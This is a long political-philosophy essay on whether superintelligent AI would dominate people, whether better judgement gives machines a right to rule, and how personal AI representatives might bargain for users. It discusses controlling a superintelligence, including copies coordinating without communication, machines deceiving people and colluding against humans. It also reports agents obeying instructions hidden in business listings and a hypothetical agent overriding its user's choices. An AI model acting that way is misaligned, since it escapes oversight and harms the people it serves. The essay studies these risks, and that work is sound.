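Pettit insists that the check on a powerful party must come from outside. A master who sincerely believes it would be wrong to interfere still dominates his slave, because he might give in to weakness or malice. Simpson notes that an internal check also counts if it makes the powerful party unable to interfere, as a phobia can. A landlord with a spare key and firm views on privacy could still let himself into a tenant's flat one day, but not if the flat is on the eleventh floor and he is too afraid of heights to go above the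 second.

Sparrow similarly distinguishes a machine that never wants to harm people from one designed so that it can never want to. He says the first would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to, while the second would leave them free. He doubts that people could build the second kind, and he also doubts that a machine with such limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck answers that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. That seems right. Even if Luck were wrong, people would lose no freedom, because on Pettit's account only an agent can dominate anyone.

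A bigger problem is who decides what people's interests are. Pettit argues that imposing your own interpretation of another person's interests on her is domination, even if you mean well. A machine with a permanently fixed idea of health might close every pub, and people would have no way to persuade it to reopen them. People would be free only if the machine's aims followed their own judgment of their interests, and if they could challenge it when it got those interests wrong. Such a machine would be harder to build than a merely benevolent one, because it must be unable to abandon the aim of serving people but still accept correction about what serving them involves.

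### Machines that restrain one another

A superintelligence strong enough to protect people from another superintelligence could also interfere with everyone else. Pettit faces the same problem with the state, which in a republic protects people from their neighbours. His solution is that citizens can resist the state, but people who could resist the protecting superintelligence would hardly have needed its protection.

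A better arrangement would have several machines, none of them strong enough to dominate people without help from the others. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, give a way of judging this, although they are writing about people. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could successfully attack her together, though neither could alone. Two neighbours who want to attack her still can't do so until each knows that the other wants to and they share a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, even raising the subject is risky, because the other person may be horrified and tell someone. Lovett and Pettit say that only a "capable team", one that already meets these conditions and lacks only the wish to attack, dominates its potential victim.

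Copies of a single model might be able to coordinate almost immediately, because each copy could predict the others' goals from its own and might arrive at the same plan without communicating. Coordination would be harder for machines built by rivals on different principles, especially if they had no private channel. It would also be harder if each machine benefited from reporting the others, though the reports would help only if someone could act on them.

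Even if rival machines kept each other in check, people would depend on that balance lasting. In the eighteenth century Poland lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria, each of which had reasons to stop the others from taking it over. In 1772 the three agreed to take a share each, and by 1795 no Polish state was left. People who rely on rival machines would want some strength of their own, so that an agreement between the machines couldn't decide everything.

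### Whether anyone is free by this standard

Simpson thinks Pettit's standard is impossible to meet even without machines. He describes a slave with three masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. If one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave plainly depends on the goodwill of those two. Simpson argues that the slave still depends on his masters' goodwill when all three are kind, and would still be wise to flatter them.

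His real-life example is a Dalit, once called an "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. Suppose that every villager sincerely comes to reject caste. Only their convictions have changed, and if a kind master's convictions don't make his slave free, the villagers' convictions can't make this man free. By the same reasoning, everybody is unfree, because everybody lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces.

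Pettit can't simply deny that loose crowds have power, because in his theory citizens control the state only if they could rise against it together. Simpson argues that a crowd able to bring down a government could also crush any one of its own members.

Lovett and Pettit reply that most crowds are not capable teams. The customers in an ordinary café could in theory throw out a stranger, but none of them has any reason to think the others would help. In a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, white customers might all have known that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the rest would back him up. They dominated that customer even if they let him drink his coffee. Citizens who would unite against an unlawful government are likely to unite against anyone who proposes a lynching, so being able to resist a government doesn't make them able to carry out a lynching.

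This works well for strangers in a park, but less well for three masters who dine together and could agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit accept that their slave may have good reason to fear that domination might soon begin, but say he isn't yet dominated, a distinction that may matter little to him. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to be sure.

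Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying, to some extent, on other people's virtue. Someone who favours a friendly superintelligence could use this against Sparrow, arguing that if we already rely on the decency of crowds, we could also rely on the decency of a machine.

A crowd has to assemble before it can overpower anyone, and some of the people in it may take the victim's side. Its members also have reason to restrain one another, since any of them could be the next victim. A superintelligence that could defeat all of humanity would need no accomplices and have nothing to fear. Kramer imagines a gentle giant with overwhelming strength who lives alone, foraging and meditating, and argues that the giant leaves his neighbours' freedom intact. Simpson remarks that the giant can't show republican freedom to be impossible for us, because no such giants exist, but building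 a superintelligence might create one.

So even if nobody can be perfectly free of domination, people can be more or less free of it, and they still have a reason not to make themselves easier to dominate.

### Will not and cannot

Two imaginary islands each have a superintelligence that runs the hospitals and gives excellent advice. Alder's machine could seize the ports, the bank and the police at any time, though it has never had that goal. Birch's machine cannot seize them, because the islanders have kept physical control of all three and its design prevents it from ever having that goal. Life on the two islands has been equally pleasant for fifty years.

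Kramer and Carter would say the islanders of Alder are less free only if their machine is more likely to interfere. Pettit would say they are already less free, because they depend on the machine's goals. As with the voting devices that never had to intervene, the islanders can't tell from the record which kind of machine they have. They would have to verify at least four other things.

The limit must hold even if the machine's aims change, so testing how it behaves with its present aims isn't enough. Inspectors would have to show either that its aims can't change, even as it learns or rewrites itself, or that it would still be unable to take the ports if they did. The limit must also bind any copies the machine makes and any successor it helps to design. Other people must be unable to remove the limit secretly, or the islanders would be subject to whoever holds the password instead of to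 the machine. People who answer to the islanders must be able to check all this without relying on the machine's own account.

Physical control of the ports looks easier to verify than a machine's inability to want something, because an engineer can disconnect the machine and check whether a port still works. But the machine could still persuade the harbour master to hand over the port, perhaps by deception, which Pettit counts as interference. The islanders would need some protection against the machine's advice as well as its physical control.

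Verification doesn't itself make anyone free. Pettit holds that a person can be dominated without knowing it, and presumably a person can also be free of domination without knowing it. If Birch's machine cannot interfere, Birch's people are free even if nobody can prove it. But without proof they would have as much reason as Alder's people to please the machine, and they would have had no good grounds for building it.

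Since Pettit asks only for adequate security, the islanders don't need certainty. But what counts as adequate should depend on what happens when the protection fails. If the law fails to deter a mugger, the police and courts can still arrest and imprison him. If the limit on a superintelligence failed once, there might be nobody left who could restore it.

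## Whether better judgement gives machines a right to rule

The islanders of Birch can reject anything their machine recommends. Suppose that after fifty years of excellent advice, some of them propose a law giving it the final say over taxes, schools and foreign policy. They think it would make these decisions better than they do, and that this settles who should make them. They aren't afraid of the machine, and it hasn't asked for this power.

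Their claim is about right and not about power. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains, a government can be an authority in practice because enough people go along with its claim to rule, whereas a legitimate authority actually has the right it claims. Plato argued that philosophers had such a right because they knew what was good. The islanders' argument is similar:

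1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whoever chooses them.
2. A superintelligence would find the better outcomes more reliably than people would.
3. Whoever would decide best should decide.
4. So a superintelligence should decide.

Few opponents deny that some outcomes are better than others. Anyone who denied it would have to say that a policy that causes a famine is no worse than one that prevents it, as long as the same people voted for both.

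More of them doubt that the machine would decide better. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of people had ever shown the knowledge and virtue that rule by the wise would require. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that a superintelligence might appear to have the knowledge. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a varied group that deliberates outperforms even very able individual experts. Rost replies that her argument assumes minds of broadly the same kind. A thousand citizens may notice what one economist misses, but a machine that had learned from all of them might notice it too.

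The literary critic David Bromwich doubts that machines think at all. He argues that thinking grows out of one person's bodily encounters with the world, and that a machine can produce only a "credible counterfeit" of the decisions that person might make (Bromwich (2026), in *Do You Want a Human World?*). Even if he is right, the islanders need only good decisions, and a machine can forecast a flood without having experienced one. His point is stronger when a hospital must decide how to treat dying patients, although a machine could ask the patients themselves.

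The remaining claim is that whoever would decide best should decide. Amodei rejects it when he compares rule by AI with autocracy, because he would keep self-government even if autocrats governed better. Philosophers disagree about whether any part of the claim is true.

### Raz and authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz accepted a qualified version. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. It has three conditions:

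- A person would act better on the reasons that apply to her if she followed the authority's directives than if she tried to follow those reasons directly.
- The authority bases its directives on those same reasons.
- The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

A mother has reason to give her children safe milk, but she can't test it. A food safety agency can, so she does better by following its rules. She must let the rules replace her own judgement about the milk, because if she obeyed only when she independently agreed, she would lose the benefit of the agency's laboratories.

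On Raz's view, a government has more authority over some people than others. A pharmacologist who knows more about a drug than the ministry does may not be bound by its ruling on whether the drug is safe. But a superintelligence would know more than the pharmacologist too. It could therefore meet Raz's first condition more widely than any human government could, for nearly everyone on building standards, epidemics and interest rates, and perhaps on whether to go to war.

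Raz's last condition is the exception. Even if a machine could pick better husbands for women than they pick for themselves, it wouldn't have authority over whom they married. Setting interest rates seems more like testing milk, because most citizens want stable prices and don't mind who provides them. Whether to permit assisted dying, or to keep teaching in a minority language, seems more like marriage, because the decision partly settles what kind of society people will share. So Raz's view would allow a superintelligence to govern a great deal, but not everything. It matters a lot who decides where the exception applies, because if the machine did, people would keep only the decisions it chose to leave them.

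It is also unclear whether people must have good grounds for thinking that an authority qualifies. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, asks whether Raz's theory contains a hidden fourth condition, that the person reliably believes the other three hold. Rost reads Raz as allowing people to judge an authority by its record without following its reasoning, provided they can assess that record independently. The islanders can see whether bridges stand and patients recover, but they can't easily tell whether a pension reform will prove wise in sixty years, or whether a war the machine claims to have prevented would ever have happened. The machine's success with bridges is weak evidence that it is right about wars, especially since a machine with bad aims would also have reason to build good bridges.

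Legislatures already delegate decisions to central banks and courts that understand the subject better than they do. Rost argues that this works because the legislature can monitor the experts and take the power back. He tests a superintelligence with a limited mandate against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to shut it down, and finds structural failures on four. He also finds that safeguards that normally work separately would fail together. For example, an auditor and a judge can each check a central bank, but both would provide little check on a machine if neither could follow what it was doing. His test is severe because a proposal fails if it misses even one requirement, and he admits that existing institutions don't fully meet all six.

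Other critics think Raz has left out something that even a good track record couldn't supply. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the authority of democratic decisions can't come entirely from how sound they tend to be. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, denies that superior intelligence gives anyone a right to command. A doctor may know exactly which drug her patient needs, and he would do better to obey her, but she has a right only to advise him. Laws are different because a flood plan, for example, fails unless everybody follows the same one. Somebody has to issue orders, but it doesn't have to be whoever wrote the plan. A parliament could enact the machine's advice, and the islanders would get most of the service Raz describes without giving the machine any authority.

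### Estlund, Brennan and the competent

The political philosopher David Estlund raised the objection in a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more political power (Cato Unbound, 2006). Estlund argued that being right about what the law should be doesn't mean you should rule. He asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and called the mistake the expert/boss fallacy.

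In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says that there is sometimes a satisfactory answer to the question of what makes someone the boss, but that "because I know best" isn't one. He thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to all reasonable citizens, including those who are mistaken. Even if one church were right about God, people outside it could reasonably refuse to be governed by its bishops.

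Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Caplan has a point, since a majority gives orders to people who never accepted its judgement. Estlund's best answer is that majority rule doesn't require anyone to accept that his neighbours are wiser than he is. But rule by a machine wouldn't require that either, so against machines Estlund has to rely more on reasonable doubt about their expertise.

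Some of that doubt might disappear. Nobody can reasonably doubt that a calculator multiplies better than people do, and after a century of accurate forecasts it might be unreasonable to doubt a machine's predictions about the effects of a tax. But a government must also decide how much today's pensioners should give up for people not yet born. Reasonable people could still disagree with the machine about that, even if they accepted all its forecasts.

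Results still matter to Estlund, who argues in a later paper that defenders of democracy have to show that it decides well enough compared with "epistocratic paternalism". An epistocracy is government by those who know most. It is harder to say how good democracy's decisions must be, and the gap in judgement between a superintelligence and people could be far wider than the gap between graduates and everyone else has ever been.

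As Caplan reports in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that expertise alone doesn't give anyone a right to rule, but defends epistocracy on the grounds that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others. If jurors convict a man without listening to the evidence, it is unjust to imprison him on their verdict, even if he had a fair chance of being on the jury himself. Brennan thinks badly informed voters do something similar to their fellow citizens, and that excluding them would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

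Whether this argument supports rule by machines depends on what counts as competent. If competence is a fixed standard, the arrival of a superintelligence doesn't make anyone less competent. But standards tend to rise as better methods become available. A surgeon who used the methods of 1850 today would be judged incompetent. If the standard for governing rose so far that no human cabinet could meet it, Brennan's argument would disqualify them all. It still wouldn't show that the machine had a right to replace them, although the machine would be the only candidate left.

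Another objection doesn't depend on anyone's rights. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the available options may depend on who is choosing, so a poor choice from a good set can beat the best choice from a worse one. For example, the citizens of a country short of water might accept strict rationing if they decided on it themselves, and their muddled version of it might achieve 80% of what is possible. If a machine decided, many of them might resent rationing and cheat, so the best policy available to the machine might achieve only 70%. The machine would then be the better judge but should still not be in charge. This objection is sound, but it would fail once people were as willing to obey the machine as they were to obey one another.

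### Mill's good despot

In *On Liberty*, Mill values choosing as a way of developing the mind. He considers government by the wise in the third chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he attacks the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot.

Mill imagines a despot with good laws and honest judges who somehow sees what is happening in every district. The result, he writes, would be "one man of superhuman mental activity" managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". A few scholars might study politics for pleasure and some officials would learn to administer, but nobody else would have a reason to think hard about public questions, because their conclusions would have no effect. Mill expected their morals to suffer as well as their minds, because people who can do nothing for their country stop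 caring about it and turn to their own comforts and their families. Someone who serves on a jury or in a parish office, by contrast, has to weigh other people's interests.

Mill judges self-government by its results, including its effect on citizens' character, and he denies that any despot could produce the best results. A superintelligence could accept this standard and try to meet it. It might run debates, require everyone to study history, and ask each town to draft a budget before the machine announces its own.

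Mill considered a despot rather like this, who allows a free press, leaves local business to local people, and consults an elected council while keeping the final say. Mill agreed that these concessions would remove many of the evils of despotism. But he argued that sooner or later the public the despot had educated would disagree with him. If the despot gave way, he would in effect be a constitutional king. If he didn't, he would have to suppress their opposition or live with permanent hostility between himself and his people.

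Unlike Mill's despot, a superintelligence might avoid conflict with the public by persuading it every time. The committee in *AI 2027* never overrules its machines because they can always explain why its objections are wrong. Citizens in that position might still become better thinkers, as pilots improve in simulators. But Mill thought that people acquired public spirit through responsibility for what happened to others, and drafting a budget that nobody intends to adopt gives them no such responsibility. The machine could provide it only by letting some of their decisions stand, including bad ones, and to that extent it would no longer be a despot.

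Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, made an exception for peoples he considered unready for self-government. He defended despotic rule over them as long as the ruler prepared them to govern themselves. A superintelligent machine could use the same argument to justify ruling all of humanity. But the argument lets the ruler decide when the people are ready. Britain found reasons for generations to think that India wasn't, and India became independent because Indians demanded it, not because Britain decided they were ready.

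### Ball's case from history

Ball's defence of human primacy doesn't rest on how well people govern or on what governing does for them. He also separates whether humans should stay in charge from whether a handover will happen. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his Harvard audience that people in the industry accept this consensus because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He doubts that it is inevitable, too. If those who think so had learned five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, he said, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is.

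Ball's positive case for continued human control is that people built society and civilisation. The Harvard Salient reports him as saying that AI systems may "join that conversation" but must recognise that it is a human one. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism".

If people earn control by having built civilisation, almost nobody alive has earned much of it. Some people's ancestors contributed more than others', but that has never seemed a good reason to give those people more votes. AI systems are also starting to contribute, and if they do most of the building over the next two centuries, they might have the larger claim to control by Ball's own reasoning.

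A more charitable reading is that he is talking about membership. A family doesn't give a brilliant house guest a vote on whether to sell the house, because the house is theirs and they have to live with the decision. They don't need to show that they are wiser than the guest or that they built the house themselves. On this reading, the history matters because it made these institutions *ours*.

The Salient's main complaint is that Ball has no account of virtue or value. It says he values human activity because it is human, whatever people do with it, and so can't explain why human rule is worth defending. The complaint is fair when applied to the history, but Ball does appeal to a value in *These Parchment Barriers*, published in August. He wrote there that no amount of discovery or growth would be worth losing individual autonomy in the long run.

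The Salient instead defends humanity by its freedom to choose and its capacity to choose well. This defence is more attractive than chauvinism but less secure. If people deserve to rule because of their virtue, a machine with more virtue deserves it more, which is the islanders' argument with "better" in place of "wiser". The same problem arises with any quality that machines could have in greater measure. Ball's appeal to membership avoids it by relying on the world being people's home, which a more virtuous machine would not change. But this appeal gives a newcomer who also has to live there no reason to accept human rule.

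### Whether machines might deserve a share

Some AI systems might one day be newcomers of that kind. A being has moral standing if its interests matter for their own sake, as a dog's do. It is unsettled whether any AI system has, or could have, such interests. If some did, laws about when to copy, alter or delete them would affect them as deeply as criminal law affects us. On a common view of democracy, people deserve a say because they must live under the decisions, a reason that isn't limited to humans.

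Bromwich thinks the idea is a delusion that the industry encourages by saying that machines "learn" in "nurseries". He mocks the inference that because we give machines duties, by forbidding them certain acts, we must also give them rights. He notes that people who make this inference never ask whether companies should be punished for what their artificial workers do. He also doubts that we learn anything when a machine says it is sad, since it has absorbed an enormous number of human descriptions of sadness. That is a good reason to distrust what machines say about themselves, but it doesn't show that they have no interests, because a machine that was sad would have absorbed the same descriptions.

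A claim of this kind differs from the islanders' argument because it depends on having interests, not on judging well. A simple machine that could suffer would therefore have a claim, while a superintelligence that experienced nothing might have none. The claim would not justify rule by machines, since it would give each machine that had it at most the same say as anyone else.

Even giving machines an equal vote would cause trouble, because software is easy to copy. A system with one vote could have a million within a day, and humans could be a minority of voters within a week. The company that trained the system could also have shaped its political opinions. Parents influence their children's politics too, but no parent can raise a million children with the same opinions. A society could reasonably refuse to give votes to machines if somebody else can choose how many there are and what opinions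 they hold.

Babies have moral standing but no vote, and adults look after their interests. People could likewise appoint trustees to speak for AI systems, so that the systems' interests counted without the systems holding power. But Mill argued, in the same chapter as his attack on the good despot, that the interests of anyone excluded from government are "always in danger of being overlooked", even when those in power mean well. He thought Parliament, for example, never looked at a question through a working man's eyes. Trustees would be more tempted than Parliament was to neglect the interests of the excluded if their own society depended on the machines' unpaid work. The American constitution of 1787 counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when it allotted seats in Congress, and enslavers chose the representatives who filled the extra seats.

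## Personal AI representatives

One proposal is to give everyone a personal AI representative as capable as the machines working for companies, governments and the rich. Mill complained that no one in Parliament saw things through a working man's eyes. If machines ran society, almost everyone might be in the working man's position unless each person had a machine of her own to speak for her.

For a woman called Nadia, who owns a bakery, it might work like this:

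1. The representative learns her aims by asking questions, observing what she chooses and letting her correct it.
2. It advises her, for example on whether to renew her lease.
3. It bargains with other people's representatives, within limits she has set, and makes agreements for her.
4. In the most ambitious versions it also acts for her in politics, by arguing for her views and perhaps casting her vote.

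Each step gives the representative more power, because Nadia can ignore advice but an agreement binds her. In return, she would not have to understand a world that moved too fast for her, just as a defendant with a good lawyer doesn't need a law degree.

### From assistant to negotiator

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone a superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps them pursue their own goals. He expects people to use it through devices such as glasses that see what they see and hear what they hear. He contrasts this with the plans of unnamed rivals, who he says would automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". But he describes only what people could do with their own lives, not how two people with superintelligent helpers would settle a disagreement or who would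 write the laws for both.

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, starts with disagreements. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and his neighbour could make a private deal that left both better off, without regulation. Such deals are rare because of transaction costs, the trouble and expense of finding everyone involved, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Krier thinks AI agents could make these costs very small.

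In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that a delivery truck could use. The family's agent announces a price for bringing diesel fumes past the house. The truck's agent compares this price with the cost of a longer route, and either pays the residents or goes another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price and clear the road for her. The agents of 10,000 poor residents could also instantly join together and name a single price for putting up with a factory's emissions.

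If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, one of them can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier suggests a club in which each owner privately enters the least she would accept, software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone gets the same price. The owner who wants the most could still gain by exaggerating, though Krier claims that nobody would. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000 and the tenth would accept $30,000. A common price that satisfies all ten must be at least $30,000, so the tenth owner sets it. If she guesses that the developer would pay each of them $40,000, she should enter that instead. Krier would also tax people on the values they claim, which would discourage bluffing but also penalise an owner who really was that attached to her house.

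Differences in wealth cause more trouble. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute just because he needs the cash. He therefore wants two kinds of negotiation, in which people would pay for what they want in commercial matters such as delivery routes but have equal votes on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. It is hard to decide which matters belong in which category, and Krier himself settles the developer's case by price. Somebody must also decide whether the factory starts with a right to pollute or the farmer with a right to clean air. Krier leaves this to existing law and democratic politics, so his proposal would still depend on a working political system.

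The idea has some official support. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines AI agents as "our faithful representatives", which would negotiate for us and check that others kept their agreements.

### Keeping one's share of influence

Even if everyone had a representative, it isn't obvious that ordinary people would keep any influence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the best-known reason to think they might. It considers the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The name comes from game theory, where the second player can't have a sure way of winning a board game if an extra move can never hurt, because the first player could use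 it too. By influence, Christiano means flexible influence, which is resources such as money that people can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

Christiano was thinking about people competing with unaligned machines, but we can apply the same reasoning to people competing with one another. If a billionaire's representative finds that land in northern Canada is a good investment, Nadia's can buy a little of it too. He will still be far richer, but he won't get richer at her expense. If she starts with a millionth of the world's wealth, she should keep about a millionth.

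At least four things would have to be true:

- Nadia's representative must be about as good as other people's. If hers earns 8% a year and her neighbour's earns 10%, and they start with equal wealth, she will have only 40% as much as he does after fifty years.
- It must be loyal to her, and not to the company that made it or to whoever pays it a commission.
- Ruthless people must have no advantage. A gangster who doesn't care whether the town survives can threaten to poison its water, but Nadia's representative can't copy him, because nobody would believe that she would do it.
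- She must be able to convey her aims. A representative that doesn't know what she wants may gain influence and use it for something else.

The law could remove some of the gangster's advantage, and Krier wants it to bind every agent, regardless of its user's instructions. But he accepts that the state itself is hard to bind, because nobody outside the state can enforce a contract with it.

Even if all four conditions held, the argument would only show that people keep the share they start with, so a refugee who starts with nothing would still have nothing. Votes are different because everyone starts with one.

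The researcher Wei Dai raised another difficulty in an exchange under Christiano's post. People make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Suppose Nadia's representative calculates that she should sell her bakery and invest in chip factories, but she wants to keep the bakery. If the machine obeys, she will fall behind people who leave everything to their machines. If it sells the bakery anyway, she no longer controls it.

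Christiano replied that he had in mind something closer to asking the AI to make money and ensure that its user stayed in control of it, rather than orders like "start a car company". Dai pointed out that Christiano had earlier described AI systems with much narrower aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was relying on the narrow version to argue that the AI would be safe, and on the broad one to argue that it could compete. Christiano said the narrow systems were only a step in training, and that the finished AI would serve what its user would want on reflection. Another participant, riceissa, objected that people would often disagree with their more reflective selves, so an AI that followed those selves might leave its actual users unhappy.

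This seems to me the most serious problem with the proposal. ↵

If Nadia's representative follows her present wishes, she may lose influence. If it follows the wishes she would have on reflection, this is close to coherent extrapolated volition for one person, and she may not recognise the result as hers. She could also keep the bakery knowing what she will lose, which would be a choice rather than a mistake. But if most people made choices like that, the people who chose otherwise would own a growing share of the world.

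### What happened when machines bargained for people

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how much a better negotiator is worth. They had nine language models haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale price and only the buyer knew the budget. The researchers then compared 39 sales that several pairings of models had all completed, using the price when DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, played both sides as the baseline.

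| Weaker model, facing DeepSeek-R1 | Price received as seller | Price paid as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14% lower | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% lower | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7% lower | 1% higher |

A seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage than the price, because she still has to pay for her stock. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive property probably accounts for much of the difference.

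Weaker models also failed to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the two most careful models. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget to the seller, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and then paid more than the retail price.

Anthropic tried something similar with real people and real goods in December 2025. In *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each employee then got an agent that wrote listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with the employee. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5,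 its smallest model.

VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports 186 deals among 69 participants, worth just over $4,000 in total. On average, Opus got sellers $2.68 more per item than the weaker agent did, and saved buyers $2.45. Since the average deal was worth about $22, the better agent changed the price by more than a tenth. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

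Krier expects users to identify bad agents quickly and abandon them, but people will not switch if they can't tell what a better agent would have got them. Colleagues trading a snowboard or a bag of ping-pong balls may not have cared enough to check. They would presumably check more carefully when selling a house, but a seller sees only one final price. To compare agents, she would need someone to test different ones on the same sale, as Anthropic did, and publish the results.

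*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a larger market, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI. A customer's gain was the value of what she wanted minus the price she paid, but the value was zero unless the business met every requirement. For example, a customer might want flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the dish costs $11 on average, the simulation values meeting all her requirements at twice that, $22. She gains $12 if she pays $10 at a restaurant that has both, and loses $9 if she pays $9 at one without music.

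When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, the best models came close to the greatest possible total gain. When the agents had to search for themselves, showing them 100 results instead of three reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, so a business could gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. Some models sent all their payments to businesses that had hidden false instructions in their descriptions, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick.

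These models are all older than the ones people use now, and newer ones probably make fewer blunders. But better models don't necessarily narrow the gap between a good representative and a poor one, because the other side's representative improves too. When Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of one family of models, the larger ones got better deals, whether buying or selling. They worry about shoppers whose phones run small models that have to bargain with a merchant's large one.

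Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a billionaire does have better lawyers, and he could pay for a representative that spends a thousand times as long on each deal. Krier also suggests state-funded "agent vouchers" to give everyone a decent representative, much as Sweden's school vouchers pay for every child's education. He would make them generous for democratic decisions and healthcare but not for parking disputes. The vouchers would give everyone a minimum standard, but they would not ensure the rough equality that strategy-stealing requires.

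Representatives that are equally good and loyal can still produce a bad result together. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three competing AI systems that book restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each makes phantom bookings to secure seats for its own users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people are unable to eat out. Krier could answer that the agents should have agreed not to make phantom bookings. They might agree if they could detect and penalise cheating, but somebody would have to set up that arrangement, and loyalty to individual users would not be enough to create it.

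### Digital stand-ins for voters

Krier would also like citizens' agents to take part in policy-making between elections. Each agent would know its citizen's values, debate policy on her behalf, delegate some questions to experts she trusted and look for compromises with millions of other agents. He doesn't want the agents to micromanage nuclear safety or monetary policy. Krier hasn't tested this proposal.

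He cites research in which AI systems summarised people's choices as a few principles and used these to reconstruct their preferences. But reconstructing choices that somebody has already made is easier than predicting her view of something new. If Nadia has never thought about assisted dying, her stand-in would have to form an opinion for her.

Accuracy alone wouldn't make stand-ins safe to use. Suppose 52% of citizens support a new railway, and stand-ins misjudge 10% of people on each side. About 51.6% of the stand-ins will vote for the railway, and it will pass. Now suppose they misjudge 10% of its supporters but none of its opponents. Only 46.8% will vote for it, and it will fail, even though these stand-ins misjudge fewer people. Stand-ins built on the same model could easily share this kind of mistake, and nobody would know without asking the citizens.

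Personal AI representatives might also weaken the secret ballot, which protects voters partly because they can't prove how they voted. If a voter could look up how her representative voted, a violent husband could make her show him, but without that record she couldn't check that it had voted as she wished.

One reader of Krier's essay pointed out that some transaction costs are useful because the effort people make shows what they care about. AI has made tailored job applications so easy to write that employers find it harder to pick out suitable candidates. Similarly, a councillor might learn much less from forty thousand objections that took no effort than from forty people coming to a meeting on a wet evening, unless she had some other way of telling how strongly people felt.

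### Who owns the representative

*The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, predicts that firms will design AI agents and make money from them. It argues that much depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several. A shopping site's agent may never mention that another site is cheaper. Meta promises everyone a personal superintelligence but earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it would have a reason to let advertisers influence what that superintelligence recommends.

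Krier describes three layers of control over an agent, in order of priority: the law, the terms of the company that provides the agent, and the user's wishes. A company could forbid its agents to discuss certain subjects, and users who disliked this could switch to another company. Krier thinks switching would be very easy. But he also wants agents to spend years learning about their users, and Nadia would be reluctant to start again with a new one. Switching would be easy only if she could take everything her old agent had learned about her to a competitor. Krier says users should control this information, but companies would have a reason to make it hard to move, so the law would probably have to require them to let users transfer it.

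The law could also impose a duty of loyalty, like the one that forbids a lawyer from secretly working for the other side. This would help with bribes and commissions, although Project Deal suggests that clients might not notice a breach. It would do less to limit the company's power. If fifty million voters used one company's representatives, the company could change how all those representatives argued and voted with a single overnight update. By Pettit's standard, the company would dominate those voters even if it never made such a change.

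Nadia could avoid this by running a representative on her own computer, where no company could alter it. But she could probably afford only a small model, and small models get worse deals. The state could pay for a better one, but people sometimes need a representative against the state. Public defenders take government money and still win cases against the government because judges and professional rules protect their independence. State-funded representatives could work too, but they would need similar protection.

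### Whether the person takes part

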